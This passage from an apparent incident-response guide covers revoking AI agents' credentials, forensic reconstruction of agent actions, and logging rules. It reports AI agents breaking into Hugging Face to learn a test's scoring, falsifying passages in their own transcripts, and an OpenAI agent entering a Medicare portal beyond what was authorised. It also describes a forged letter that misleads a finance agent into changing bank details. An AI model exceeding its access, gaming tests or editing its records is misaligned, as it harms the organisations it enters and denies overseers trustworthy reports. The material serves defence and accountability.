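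Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, ran into this problem in 2023 despite having much better records than the council. That October, attackers who had broken into Okta obtained a set of Cloudflare's credentials. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas recount in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that Cloudflare meant to replace them all, but missed one token and three service accounts out of thousands because staff wrongly believed they were unused. An intruder began trying the missed credentials on 14 November.

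Two days later, the intruder used one of the service accounts to create what looked like an ordinary employee's account, as a spare in case Cloudflare removed the first. On 22 November they also installed a remote-control program. An alarm on the following day began the clean-up:

- 16:00: an automatic alert reports that someone has added the service account to an administrators' group.
- 16:35: Cloudflare disables the service account.
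- 17:23: it finds and disables the spare account.
- 21:31: it blocks the intruder's known network addresses.
- 10:44 the next day: the last known activity by the intruder.
- 11:59: Cloudflare removes the remote-control program.

Cloudflare disabled the first account within 35 minutes, but the intruder's last known activity came more than 18 hours later. The company later replaced more than 5,000 credentials and examined 4,893 systems. The intruder was a skilled human, probably working for a government, and an AI agent that had made a mistake would be less likely to hide a spare account. But any organisation with a shared service account could make the original error of failing to replace a credential because nobody thought it was in use.

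The theft of tokens from Drift in August 2025 showed how hard it is to revoke enough access when one product connects to many others. Drift is an AI chat agent for company websites, and its owner, Salesloft, held tokens that gave it access to customers' other systems. An intruder stole these tokens; the agent itself did not misbehave. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder used them between 8 and 18 August to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

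On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, but this was too narrow. On 28 August Google's investigators confirmed that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially stolen.

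The Drift theft may have led to another breach. In autumn 2025, intruders reached Salesforce data through Gainsight, another connected product. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that a hacking group claimed to have broken into Gainsight with tokens from the Drift theft. Gainsight had confirmed that it was a victim of that theft, but the group's account of the later break-in is unconfirmed.

### How long leaked credentials stay valid

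Broader measurements suggest that incomplete revocation like this is normal. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, retested credentials that had leaked and were valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026, so fewer than one in ten of those that worked in 2025 had stopped working a year later. Some of the working credentials may belong to test accounts that nobody cares about.

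One possible explanation is that the owners never found out about the leaks. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Keys on Doormats*. They searched about 10 million websites and found 1,748 working keys to 14 services, including cloud and payment providers. The keys had been public for an average of 12 months. The researchers then emailed the owners and checked what happened.

Within two weeks, the number of keys on display fell by half, from 1,405 to 706. But the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865, and on day 172 it was still 660. Many owners had apparently taken the key off the page without cancelling it, so anyone who had already copied it could still use it. Demir and colleagues suggest that some owners thought removing the key was enough, and that others used it for several purposes, which made revoking it disruptive. The council has the same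 problem with SVC_FIN. Not every owner was warned, since the emails reached only about 71% of the affected sites.

Owners can also be wrong about what a key allows. One of the keys belonged to a developer of software for radio transmitters, used in drones and toys around the world. The developer first said the key could only read public files, then checked and found that it gave full control.

GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for agents' MCP connections and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked, though its study was not designed to measure agents' credentials. It partly blames popular set-up guides, whose instructions often include putting keys directly in these files.

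An organisation without good logs can still look for what an agent left behind. The council could compare today's accounts, scheduled tasks and permissions with those in a backup from before the agent started, and investigate everything new. It should also replace every password and key it finds on the agent's machine, even those nobody thinks are in use. Replacing a key also disables any copies the agent sent elsewhere, which the comparison would miss.

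### Running a revocation drill

An organisation can find most of these problems in advance by practising. The council's drill might go as follows:

1. A tester copies the agent's credential to another machine and uses it to make a harmless request every few seconds. The tester also keeps one session open.
2. A colleague plants a few leftovers, such as a spare account with no permissions, a scheduled task that does nothing and a copy of a test key.
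3. The tester reports a pretend emergency to whoever is on duty, and starts a clock.
4. The staff on duty withdraw the agent's access and look for anything it has left behind.
5. The tester notes when the last request succeeds, both through a new sign-in and through the open session.
6. The staff restore the service and list everything else that stopped working.

The tester needs the copied credential because someone who only watched the agent would count a drill as a success even if it stopped the process but left the password working. The planted items give the council a known total to compare with what staff found, which it can't get from a real incident with poor logs. The results below are invented.

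| Measure | First drill | After repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision time | 35 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Propagation time | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Remaining credential life | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Calls possible at 40 a minute | 3,880 | 640 |
| Planted items found | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Other work interrupted | Both nightly jobs | None |

A single drill can mislead because delays vary. Someone who tests a Google key once might measure a delay of 8 minutes and plan around it, but the same type of key can keep working for 23. The council should also hold at least one drill at night, when its agent is working and its managers are asleep. The first drill can use a test copy of the finance system, but this probably won't reveal which live jobs depend on the account.

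### What an organisation can and cannot undo

The altered bank details are easy to correct once someone knows the old account number. The finance log doesn't keep old values, so the council would have to get the number from a backup or from the supplier. Restoring the whole database from day 2 would also recover it, but would erase six weeks of legitimate work.

Reversing many changes is harder. Suppose the agent made 2,400 wrong changes in an hour while a nightly job was also running. The log lists both sets of changes under the same account, SVC_FIN, so the council can't tell which ones to reverse. It could reverse everything the account did in that hour and run the job again, but only if it had the old values. If a finance officer had since corrected an affected record by hand, restoring the old value would erase the correction. Fixing a supplier's record in the finance system also doesn't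 fix a report or another database that has already used it.

A payment is different because the money leaves the council's control. The council's bank could try to recover the day 10 payment, but a fraudster would probably have moved the money within hours. The council can record the loss in its accounts, but it probably still owes the supplier. A delay before paying into a new account is therefore more useful than a fast response afterwards.

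Revoking access can prevent further copying, but it cannot undo earlier reads. During the Drift theft, the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes on 17 August, according to Cloudflare (2025). Salesloft revoked the tokens three days later, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August.

Cloudflare could still make part of the stolen data useless. It searched the copied text for credentials that customers had pasted into their messages, found 104 tokens for its own service and replaced them all. It could not do the same for the customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, so it could only warn the people affected.

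Even this partial repair depended on knowing what the intruder had taken. The intruder had deleted the copying job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs. The council has no record of reads, so it would have to treat everything SVC_FIN could open as copied. It could replace any passwords in that data but could not undo the exposure of employees' home addresses.

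## Reconstructing events after an incident

Even if the council cancelled every credential on day 45, it would still need a forensic reconstruction to find out what happened on day 3. This means working out who did what, and in what order, from the evidence that survives. When an AI agent is involved, investigators also want to know what information the model had when it chose an action and why it chose that one. These are usually the hardest things to recover.

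### Preserving evidence and building a timeline

A reconstruction has five main steps:

1. Preserve the evidence, starting with whatever will disappear first.
2. Put the events from every source into one list, noting where each came from and the time its source gives.
3. Correct the times for time zones and inaccurate clocks.
4. Check each important event against a second, independent source.
5. State what the evidence cannot show.

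Evidence disappears at different speeds. The contents of a machine's memory vanish when someone switches it off, the council's login records last 30 days, and backups may last a year. On the day it discovers the problem, the council should ask its bank, its email provider and the model's supplier to keep their records, because each may delete data on its own schedule. Investigators then work on copies and record the hash of each original, so that they can show later that nobody has altered it.

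Stopping an agent can destroy evidence, because ending its software clears whatever it held in memory. Blocking the agent's machine at the firewall leaves the machine's memory and disk intact. If the agent runs on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one), staff can block it, save a snapshot of its memory and disk, and then stop the software. This takes a few minutes. If the agent is still doing damage by a route the firewall doesn't block, stopping it matters more than preserving the evidence.

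Clocks cause more trouble than one might expect. Suppose the agent's machine records its request at 01:14:07 in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is 02:14:07 in British summer time, and the finance log records the change at 02:14:09. On day 45 an investigator finds that the finance server's clock is 86 seconds fast. Subtracting 86 seconds would put the change at 02:12:43, well before the agent's request, and would seem to clear the agent. But this clock gains two seconds a day, so on day 3 it was much more accurate:

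error on day 3 = error on day 45 − (days between × daily gain) = 86 − (42 × 2) = 2 seconds

The corrected time of the change is 02:14:07, which matches the request. The investigator can measure the daily gain by comparing the times of ordinary invoice changes that appear in both records on several dates. Precision matters because an agent making 40 calls a minute makes 56 in 84 seconds, so it is easy to match a log entry with the wrong call.

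Two records corroborate each other only if they come from separate observations. For example, an agent's transcript might show a successful change that also appears in the list of overnight changes the agent emails to a finance officer each morning. Both records come from the agent software, so they could contain the same mistake. The finance log could corroborate them because it is a separate observation.

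### What an agent leaves on a disk

How much an investigator can recover depends heavily on the agent software. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026) examines OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram. OpenClaw can run commands, control a web browser, send emails and carry out scheduled tasks. Gruber and Hilgert believe theirs is the first forensic study of a personal AI assistant.

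Gruber and Hilgert first read OpenClaw's source code to see where it might store data. They then installed it on a virtual machine and saved a disk image, a complete copy of the disk, before and after each action they performed, such as setting it up or sending it a request. A program compared each pair of images and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared, or changed its name, contents or timestamps. After filtering out changes from the operating system's background activity, they opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed.

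Gruber and Hilgert knew exactly what had happened between the two images, so their comparison is strong evidence that a particular action leaves a particular trace. Investigators of real incidents rarely have an image from just before the event. They can still use the list of file locations that the comparison produced, and Gruber and Hilgert have released a program that collects and matches the files automatically.

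The study sorts the evidence into five kinds:

| Kind of evidence | What it helps to establish | Example in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | How the agent reached a decision | The model's reasoning, or a summary of it |
| Identity and configuration | What the agent was set up to do | The settings file and older copies of it |
| Knowledge | What the agent knew | Daily notes and a profile of the user |
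| Communication | Who told the agent what | Messages and attachments |
| Actions | What the agent did | Tool calls, results and the history of scheduled tasks |

Session transcripts are the richest source because they contain evidence of all five kinds. OpenClaw saves each conversation as a file containing the user's messages, the model's replies and every tool call with its inputs. An identifier links each call to its result, which has a timestamp and shows whether the call failed. An investigator can often trace a user's request through the model's reasoning to a command and its output. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the file, so the transcript survives.

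Transcripts can also mislead. If the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent's transcript labels its instructions as coming from a "user", although the main agent wrote them. An investigator who trusted the label could blame a person for the agent's own decision. With some models, OpenClaw also hides the reasoning and tool calls from the user, so a transcript entry is poor evidence that the user knew about an action. Gruber and Hilgert suggest sorting each action into one of four categories: the user asked for it directly, the agent inferred it from an ambiguous request, the agent began it unprompted, or the evidence is inconclusive.

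Other agent software may leave much less evidence. Gruber and Hilgert compared their results with an earlier study of AutoGen, a Microsoft framework for building groups of agents. That study recovered no structured records of tool calls, partly because AutoGen had phased out the logging feature that might have supplied them. An organisation should check what records its agent software leaves before an incident occurs.

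### What a good transcript leaves out

OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours. These logs record the start and end of each tool call separately from the transcript, so a call that appears in the logs but not in the transcript may mean that someone has edited the transcript. This check is impossible once the logs are gone. The clean-up runs mainly when the program starts, so restarting a misbehaving agent, a natural thing to try, may destroy the evidence.

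OpenClaw also does not save the model's full context, meaning all the text the model received before it replied. The software assembles this text from the conversation, the agent's notes, its settings and a list of tools, all of which change over time. An investigator can approximate the settings from the last backup before the incident. The transcript shows edits the agent made to its own notes, but not edits the user made directly. In a long session, OpenClaw replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, so the model may have received less of the conversation than the transcript contains.

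The record of the model's reasoning is often incomplete too, because the model's supplier decides how much to return. Gruber and Hilgert report that the suppliers of Claude and Gemini provide summaries and either withhold or encrypt the original reasoning. They found the summaries from one Gemini model insightful. But they also cite research showing that models' stated reasoning frequently omits what influenced their answers, so even a complete record would be uncertain evidence of why a model acted as it did.

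Finally, an agent may act differently on the same input. When Gruber and Hilgert asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes edited a file of regular duties. They attribute this to the model's partly random choices, slight differences in its context from run to run, and different responses from outside services. Settings and credential files, which ordinary code creates, appeared in the same places every time.

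Rerunning a task is a weak way to test what an agent did. If a particular forged letter misleads an agent 5% of the time, ten reruns would all look harmless with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so harmless reruns do not clear the agent. A harmful rerun shows only that the agent could have acted that way during the incident.

The study covers only one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, leaves out memory and network traffic, and does not test how long the traces last. OpenClaw changes quickly, so the list of file locations will probably go out of date sooner than the five kinds of evidence.

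### The Hugging Face intrusion

Two incidents in 2026 produced much more evidence than a single assistant on a test machine. They show what evidence survives and how investigators can use it. In both, however, the agents came from outside the organisation whose systems they entered, so the incidents do not show how an agent behaves when an organisation has deployed it among its own staff.

The larger incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days. At that point the company did not know which model had carried out the attack.

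Investigators first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models, but the suppliers' safeguards blocked their requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Few organisations will have the hardware or staff to do this at short notice, so any that plan to use AI for an investigation should first test their chosen model on old attack logs.

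Hugging Face followed up on 27 July with a technical timeline, which Willison calls "extremely detailed" in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier quotes the timeline's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, which they grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July.

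Most of this detail came from a machine outside Hugging Face that the agents had used as a base. While ending the intrusion, the company recovered some of the agents' logs from that machine, which it then matched with its own platform logs. The match is valuable because the two sets of logs were recorded separately, with the agents' logs showing the commands they ran and the platform logs showing what reached Hugging Face. But the company could not have counted on getting the outside logs, and it recovered only part of them, so 17,600 is a minimum.

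noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 3,779 agent actions on 9 July, 1,135 on the 10th, 7,677 on the 11th, 3,892 on the 12th and 1,130 on the 13th. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents did not enter Hugging Face's live systems until 11 July. The 4,914 actions on the first two days, 28% of the total, therefore came before the break-in, and Hugging Face's own logs would probably have shown few of them. Dubach also notes that Hugging Face later corrected its account of the duration to about four and a half days for the whole campaign, including about two and a half inside its infrastructure.

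Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed, so their number is a poor measure of the damage. It also quotes Adrien Carreira, who worked on the timeline, as saying that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud service in a mode that only simulates the result. An investigator whose logs listed the requests but not their outcomes might have reported deletions that never happened. The agents' confirmed access to customer content was limited to some records about search queries and five datasets that appeared to be connected with the test they were taking.

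### What OpenAI's records added

Hugging Face had good evidence of what happened but weaker evidence of who did it and why. The summary refers to "the agent" as if only one were involved. Its claim that the aim was to steal the test's solutions is an inference, and it comes with an explicit caution.

OpenAI held the records needed to check this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' full reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another, all of which OpenAI let the three investigators examine. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They counted about 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the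 test's automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

Their conclusion about motive is more convincing than Hugging Face's because they could read what the agents wrote as they planned. Hugging Face's platform logs are better evidence of what happened inside the company. Agents could alter some of their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts they checked. This is a practical reason to keep a tamper-evident log where the agent cannot reach it.

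The investigation also depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, could remove non-public information from their report, and allowed at most 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They state that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

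Wijk and colleagues' findings improved as they got access to more data. After their first two visits they pointed out gaps in the data, and OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. On the third visit they learned that a name they had taken for a phase of a project belonged to an agent. Their analysis still had limits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They had to reconstruct the timestamps in their graphs, and their data lacked a small part of the communication of the agents under investigation. They do not know why so many of those agents stopped early on 12 July.

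OpenAI and Hugging Face each had half of the evidence and were slow to connect the two halves. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the announcement on 16 July and discovered the attack on its own systems on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials it had found during its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised only then that both companies were investigating the same incident.

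Investigators cannot answer some questions from any victim's logs. The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation should establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Investigators would need access to the developer to establish any of this, and METR says the investigation could take weeks or months.

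### The Medicare statistics portal

Hugging Face noticed its own intrusion. The Australian agency in the second incident learned of one from the company whose agent was responsible.

Services Australia, which runs the country's Medicare health scheme, operates the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website that produces figures on Australian health spending. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the safeguards usual in public models was researching medical spending when it got into parts of the service that the government says were not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released in November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on the Guardian's reporting, adds when Services Australia contacted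 the Australian Signals Directorate and OpenAI.

| Australian Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails a public Services Australia inbox |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms a vulnerability and tells the Australian Signals Directorate |
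| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which is also correct because it was still 18 June in the United States and in UTC. An investigator who merged the two sides' records without converting the times could easily count one incident as two.

The Australian government and OpenAI at first gave different public accounts of what the agent had done. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government said the agent had accessed non-public files as well as public ones. Albanese also said that the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published account mentioned only aggregate health statistics and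 the names of internal files, and did not confirm that the agent had written anything.

A day later, outside evidence cast doubt on whether there had been a break-in. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reports a review of old copies of the website's code in the Internet Archive. The code directed visitors to a guest entrance that required no password. The site had also produced temporary chart images for years, and these could have been the files Albanese mentioned. Neither side had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders could not check either explanation.

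In an email to the agency on 10 September, quoted by Information Age, OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back "a small test file on the server". OpenAI had therefore told the agency privately about the written file two weeks before publishing an account that left it out. The agency's testers separately confirmed that the vulnerability existed. On 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites in ways they were not authorised to.

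It is well established that the agent went further than an ordinary visitor could and wrote at least one file. The archived code may explain how the agent got in without an account, but it does not explain the access to internal program files. The emails and texts released in November show what people reported to one another. They are not server logs, so they don't show whether the agent wrote anything besides the test file.

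The evidence that the agent saw no patient records is weaker than it first appears. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no sign that the agent had seen any. Albanese said much the same, adding "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). If the government based its statement on OpenAI's email, the two statements count as one piece of evidence. A complete transcript would show everything the agent had requested and received, so OpenAI was in a good position to know. But it had an interest in the answer. An independent check would require either the agency's logs from June or access to OpenAI's transcripts.

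The agency depended on OpenAI most of all to learn that there was something to investigate. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email. Services Australia could test its own website for the vulnerability, but this would show only that a break-in was possible. OpenAI held the records of the agent's task and reasoning.

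OpenAI took a long time to find and share that evidence. Its security team came across the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs, and waited at least 29 days before sending the email. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. By October, its wider review covered about 50 petabytes of data, cost more than $500,000 a day and had led it to notify over 100 organisations.

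The email arrived 83 days after the breach. Some reports give 84 days because they count from the American date of the breach, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. An organisation that kept its logs for 30 days, as the council does with login records, would have had none left from June. If it had kept searchable logs for six months, the American minimum, it could still have compared them with OpenAI's account.

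### Getting evidence from other organisations

The council is in a stronger position than either victim because it chose its agent's supplier and has a contract with it. The council can agree in advance how long the supplier keeps the text of requests and replies, and how quickly the supplier must preserve them after an incident. The contract should also state whether the council can obtain the model's reasoning, and require the supplier to report any misbehaviour it discovers. That report should go to a named person as well as a monitored address, because OpenAI's email sat in the Services Australia inbox for almost 36 hours.

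Other outside records can be just as useful. A bank records where a payment went, an email provider may keep messages deleted locally, and a supplier has its own copy of each invoice. These records survive if someone alters the council's files, and the people who keep them usually have no stake in whether an agent or an employee was to blame. The Internet Archive provided such a record in the Medicare dispute, but it could show only the website's earlier code, not what the agent did there.

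### The council's final account

Suppose the council's agent software keeps transcripts as OpenClaw does. The runtime logs from day 3 are gone, and the model's supplier deleted its copies after 30 days. The council has weekly backups of the finance database from day 2 and day 9. The details that follow are invented.

The backups supply the values missing from the finance log. The supplier's old account number is in the day 2 backup, and the new one is in the day 9 backup. The log shows only one change to that supplier's record between those dates, at 02:14 on day 3, so that change must have replaced the old number with the new one. If there had been two changes, the backups could not have shown what the number was between them.

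The bank's record, which unlike the council's statement includes the receiving account, shows that £18,400 went to the new number on day 10.

The transcript links the change to the agent. At 02:13 the agent opened an emailed letter that appeared to come from the supplier and gave new bank details. At 02:14:07 (converted from UTC), it sent the finance system a request containing the same account number that appears in the day 9 backup. The system returned a message that the change had succeeded. The email, which is still in the council's mailbox, came from an address that differs from the supplier's by one letter, and the supplier said by telephone that it had not sent it.

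The council also checks whether anyone else could have made the change. The finance log lists 240 changes under SVC_FIN between midnight and 06:00. The transcripts account for 80 of them, including the one at 02:14, and the files that the nightly jobs loaded account for the other 160. This leaves no changes to attribute to an employee or an intruder using the same password.

To look for other victims, staff compare every supplier's current bank details with a backup from before the agent started. Seven account numbers differ. Staff call all seven suppliers, and all but the original victim confirm that they had asked for the change.

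The investigator then gives the agent the same letter 100 times in a test copy of the finance system, and the agent changes the account number 88 times. This shows that the letter can mislead the agent, but not that it did so on day 3.

| Finding | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The account number changed at 02:14 on day 3 | Two backups and the finance log | Established |
| The agent made the change | Transcript, finance log and the count of that night's changes | Established |
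| £18,400 went to the new account on day 10 | The bank's payment record | Established |
| The letter did not come from the supplier | Original email and a call to the supplier | Established |
| The letter caused the agent to make the change | Order of events, summary of the model's reasoning and tests | Probable |
| Nobody approved the change | No approval in the transcript or staff emails | Probable |
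| The agent did not open the payroll | Transcripts, with no read log to check them against | Probable |
| Who signed in as SVC_FIN on day 3, and from where | Login records expired on day 33 | Unrecoverable |
| What other users of SVC_FIN read | The finance system never logged reads | Unrecoverable |
| Everything the model had in its context | The agent software never saved it | Unrecoverable |

The finding that the agent made the change replaces the earlier estimate of 76%, which relied only on the habits of SVC_FIN's users. The finding can still be challenged, because the transcript is an ordinary file that an administrator could have edited. But a forger would have had to match the finance log to within a couple of seconds, get the account number right and keep the night's total consistent. The finding would remain at the lowest tier of the strict HANSARD scale, since the council had no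 protected recording, but it is solid enough for deciding what to do about the agent.

The council's records don't identify who sent the letter. The bank that received the £18,400 knows who opened the account, and the police can ask for the name, but that person may only have lent the account to the fraudster. The council also can't rule out that an employee helped by telling the fraudster when a large invoice was due.

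It is also unclear whether anyone opened the payroll. The transcripts suggest that the agent did not, but no record covers SVC_FIN's other six users or anyone who had copied the password, so the council may still have to warn its employees.

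## Whether to deploy agents before the logs are repaired

The transcripts that the agent software happened to keep were the main reason the council could prove that its agent had changed the bank details. The council now has to decide whether to let the agent resume work while the finance log is as poor as before. The law settles this question for only a few organisations.

### What the rules require

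The EU's AI Act explicitly requires logs of what AI systems do, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some of these are parts of regulated products such as lifts and toys. Others are used in sensitive fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also lists critical infrastructure.

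Three articles deal with logs, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out:

- Article 12: a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 19: the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
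- Article 26(6): the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must keep the logs under its own control for at least as long.

Other laws, especially on data protection, can override the six months.

Article 12 lists exact fields only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the article does not mention the previous value of a changed record or the person who set the task. The duties also cover only the logs that the AI system generates. An employer could keep every log from its recruitment agent and comply with these three articles, even if the old personnel database behind the agent recorded nothing.

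An invoice agent would probably not be high-risk, because paying suppliers is not one of the listed fields, but an agent that ranked job applicants probably would be. The example council is in England, where the Act does not generally apply. An organisation that adapts a general-purpose assistant for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. The Act exempts systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people.

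These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They moved the date for the sensitive fields from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

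Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes an exception for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore install a recruitment agent in November 2027 and avoid the logging duties for years. Replacing the agent's model might count as a significant change, in which case few agents would stay exempt for long.

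The US has no equivalent set of rules for agents. NIST is writing "overlays", which adapt its catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated on 20 October 2026, lists one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents. By then, the only outline NIST had released was for predictive AI. Federal agencies must still apply the underlying controls, including least privilege and logging, but without the overlays they have to work out for themselves how to apply them to an agent.

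The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) came out of a conference in May and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of its ten principles for agents is auditability, which means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during its work and afterwards. The consensus advises developers to log tool calls, inputs, results and reasoning, including rejected plans, and advises deployers to protect those logs against tampering.

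Bengio and colleagues also claim that regulators are converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. This overstates the EU's position, because Article 12 does not mention tamper-evidence. They describe the consensus as "not a policy document" and their findings on agents as exploratory.

| Document | Who must follow it | Status in early December 2026 |
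|---|---|---|
| AI Act's logging duties | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in the EU | Apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| OMB's 2026 logging memorandum | US federal agencies | In force |
| NIST's overlays for agents | Nobody | Planned |
| Singapore Consensus | Nobody | Published |

Most organisations therefore have to decide for themselves whether their logs are good enough for an agent.

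### The case for waiting

Nian and colleagues argue that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". They want auditability to be a design requirement. They do not say that deployment must wait for it, but a cautious manager could reasonably conclude that it should. An organisation that cannot tell whether its agent broke a rule cannot correct the fault or give an honest answer to anyone the agent harmed, and it cannot fill in the missing records later.

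Some evidence also suggests that common agent software is not ready. Nian and colleagues scanned six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted unchecked input from the model. They argue that software with such basic faults is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This evidence is only indirect, because the scan measured security, not logging. The researchers also used their own scanner, and some of the projects are research prototypes that no council would buy.

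Accountability in the everyday sense does not always depend on logs. The council could promise to pay any supplier who loses money through its agent, whoever was at fault. This would deal fairly with losses that people notice, but it would not help an employee whose payroll record someone had copied, because neither the employee nor the council would know. The case for waiting until the logs are repaired is therefore strongest where harm would leave no other trace.

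The argument also supports waiting for a good record, but that record need not come from the old system. A checkpoint that checks an agent's calls before they run can create one, and Nian and colleagues themselves regard such checks as one of the main ways to make agents auditable. Building a checkpoint for one agent is a far smaller project than repairing an organisation's logs, which one US agency expected to take more than nine years.

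### The case for starting small

Six national cyber agencies, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, issued joint guidance in May 2026. According to TechInformed, they advise starting with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and expanding an agent's autonomy later. They warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also want security controls in place from the outset, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

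The agencies gave this advice knowing that agents can be hard to hold to account. A&O Shearman lists reduced accountability among the risks the guidance addresses, and CISA (2026) named "accountability gaps" when it announced the guidance. An organisation that uses narrow permissions and a checkpoint can limit the damage and keep its own record. It will also learn which tasks the agent does badly while mistakes still do little harm.

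The council does not have to choose between blocking harmful actions and recording them, because a checkpoint does both. Some people would argue that blocking matters more, but Nian and colleagues reply that someone still has to explain a blocked action, trace an allowed one and know who overrode a block.

The weakness of a gradual start is that poor logs can make an agent look safe. Suppose an agent completes a number of tasks and nobody notices any harm. At 95% confidence, the highest harm rate consistent with that result is roughly:

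highest plausible harm rate = 3 ÷ (number of tasks × share of harms that someone would notice)

After 1,000 tasks, the formula gives 0.3% if staff would notice every harm, but 1.5% if they would notice only one in five. If they would notice none, the clean record is no evidence of safety. The formula also assumes that later tasks resemble earlier ones. A fraudster has little reason to attack an agent that looks up library opening hours, so a good year at that job is weak evidence of how the agent would handle a forged letter. Before giving an agent more access, the council should fully check a sample of its work and test it on the new task.

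### Scripts and shared accounts

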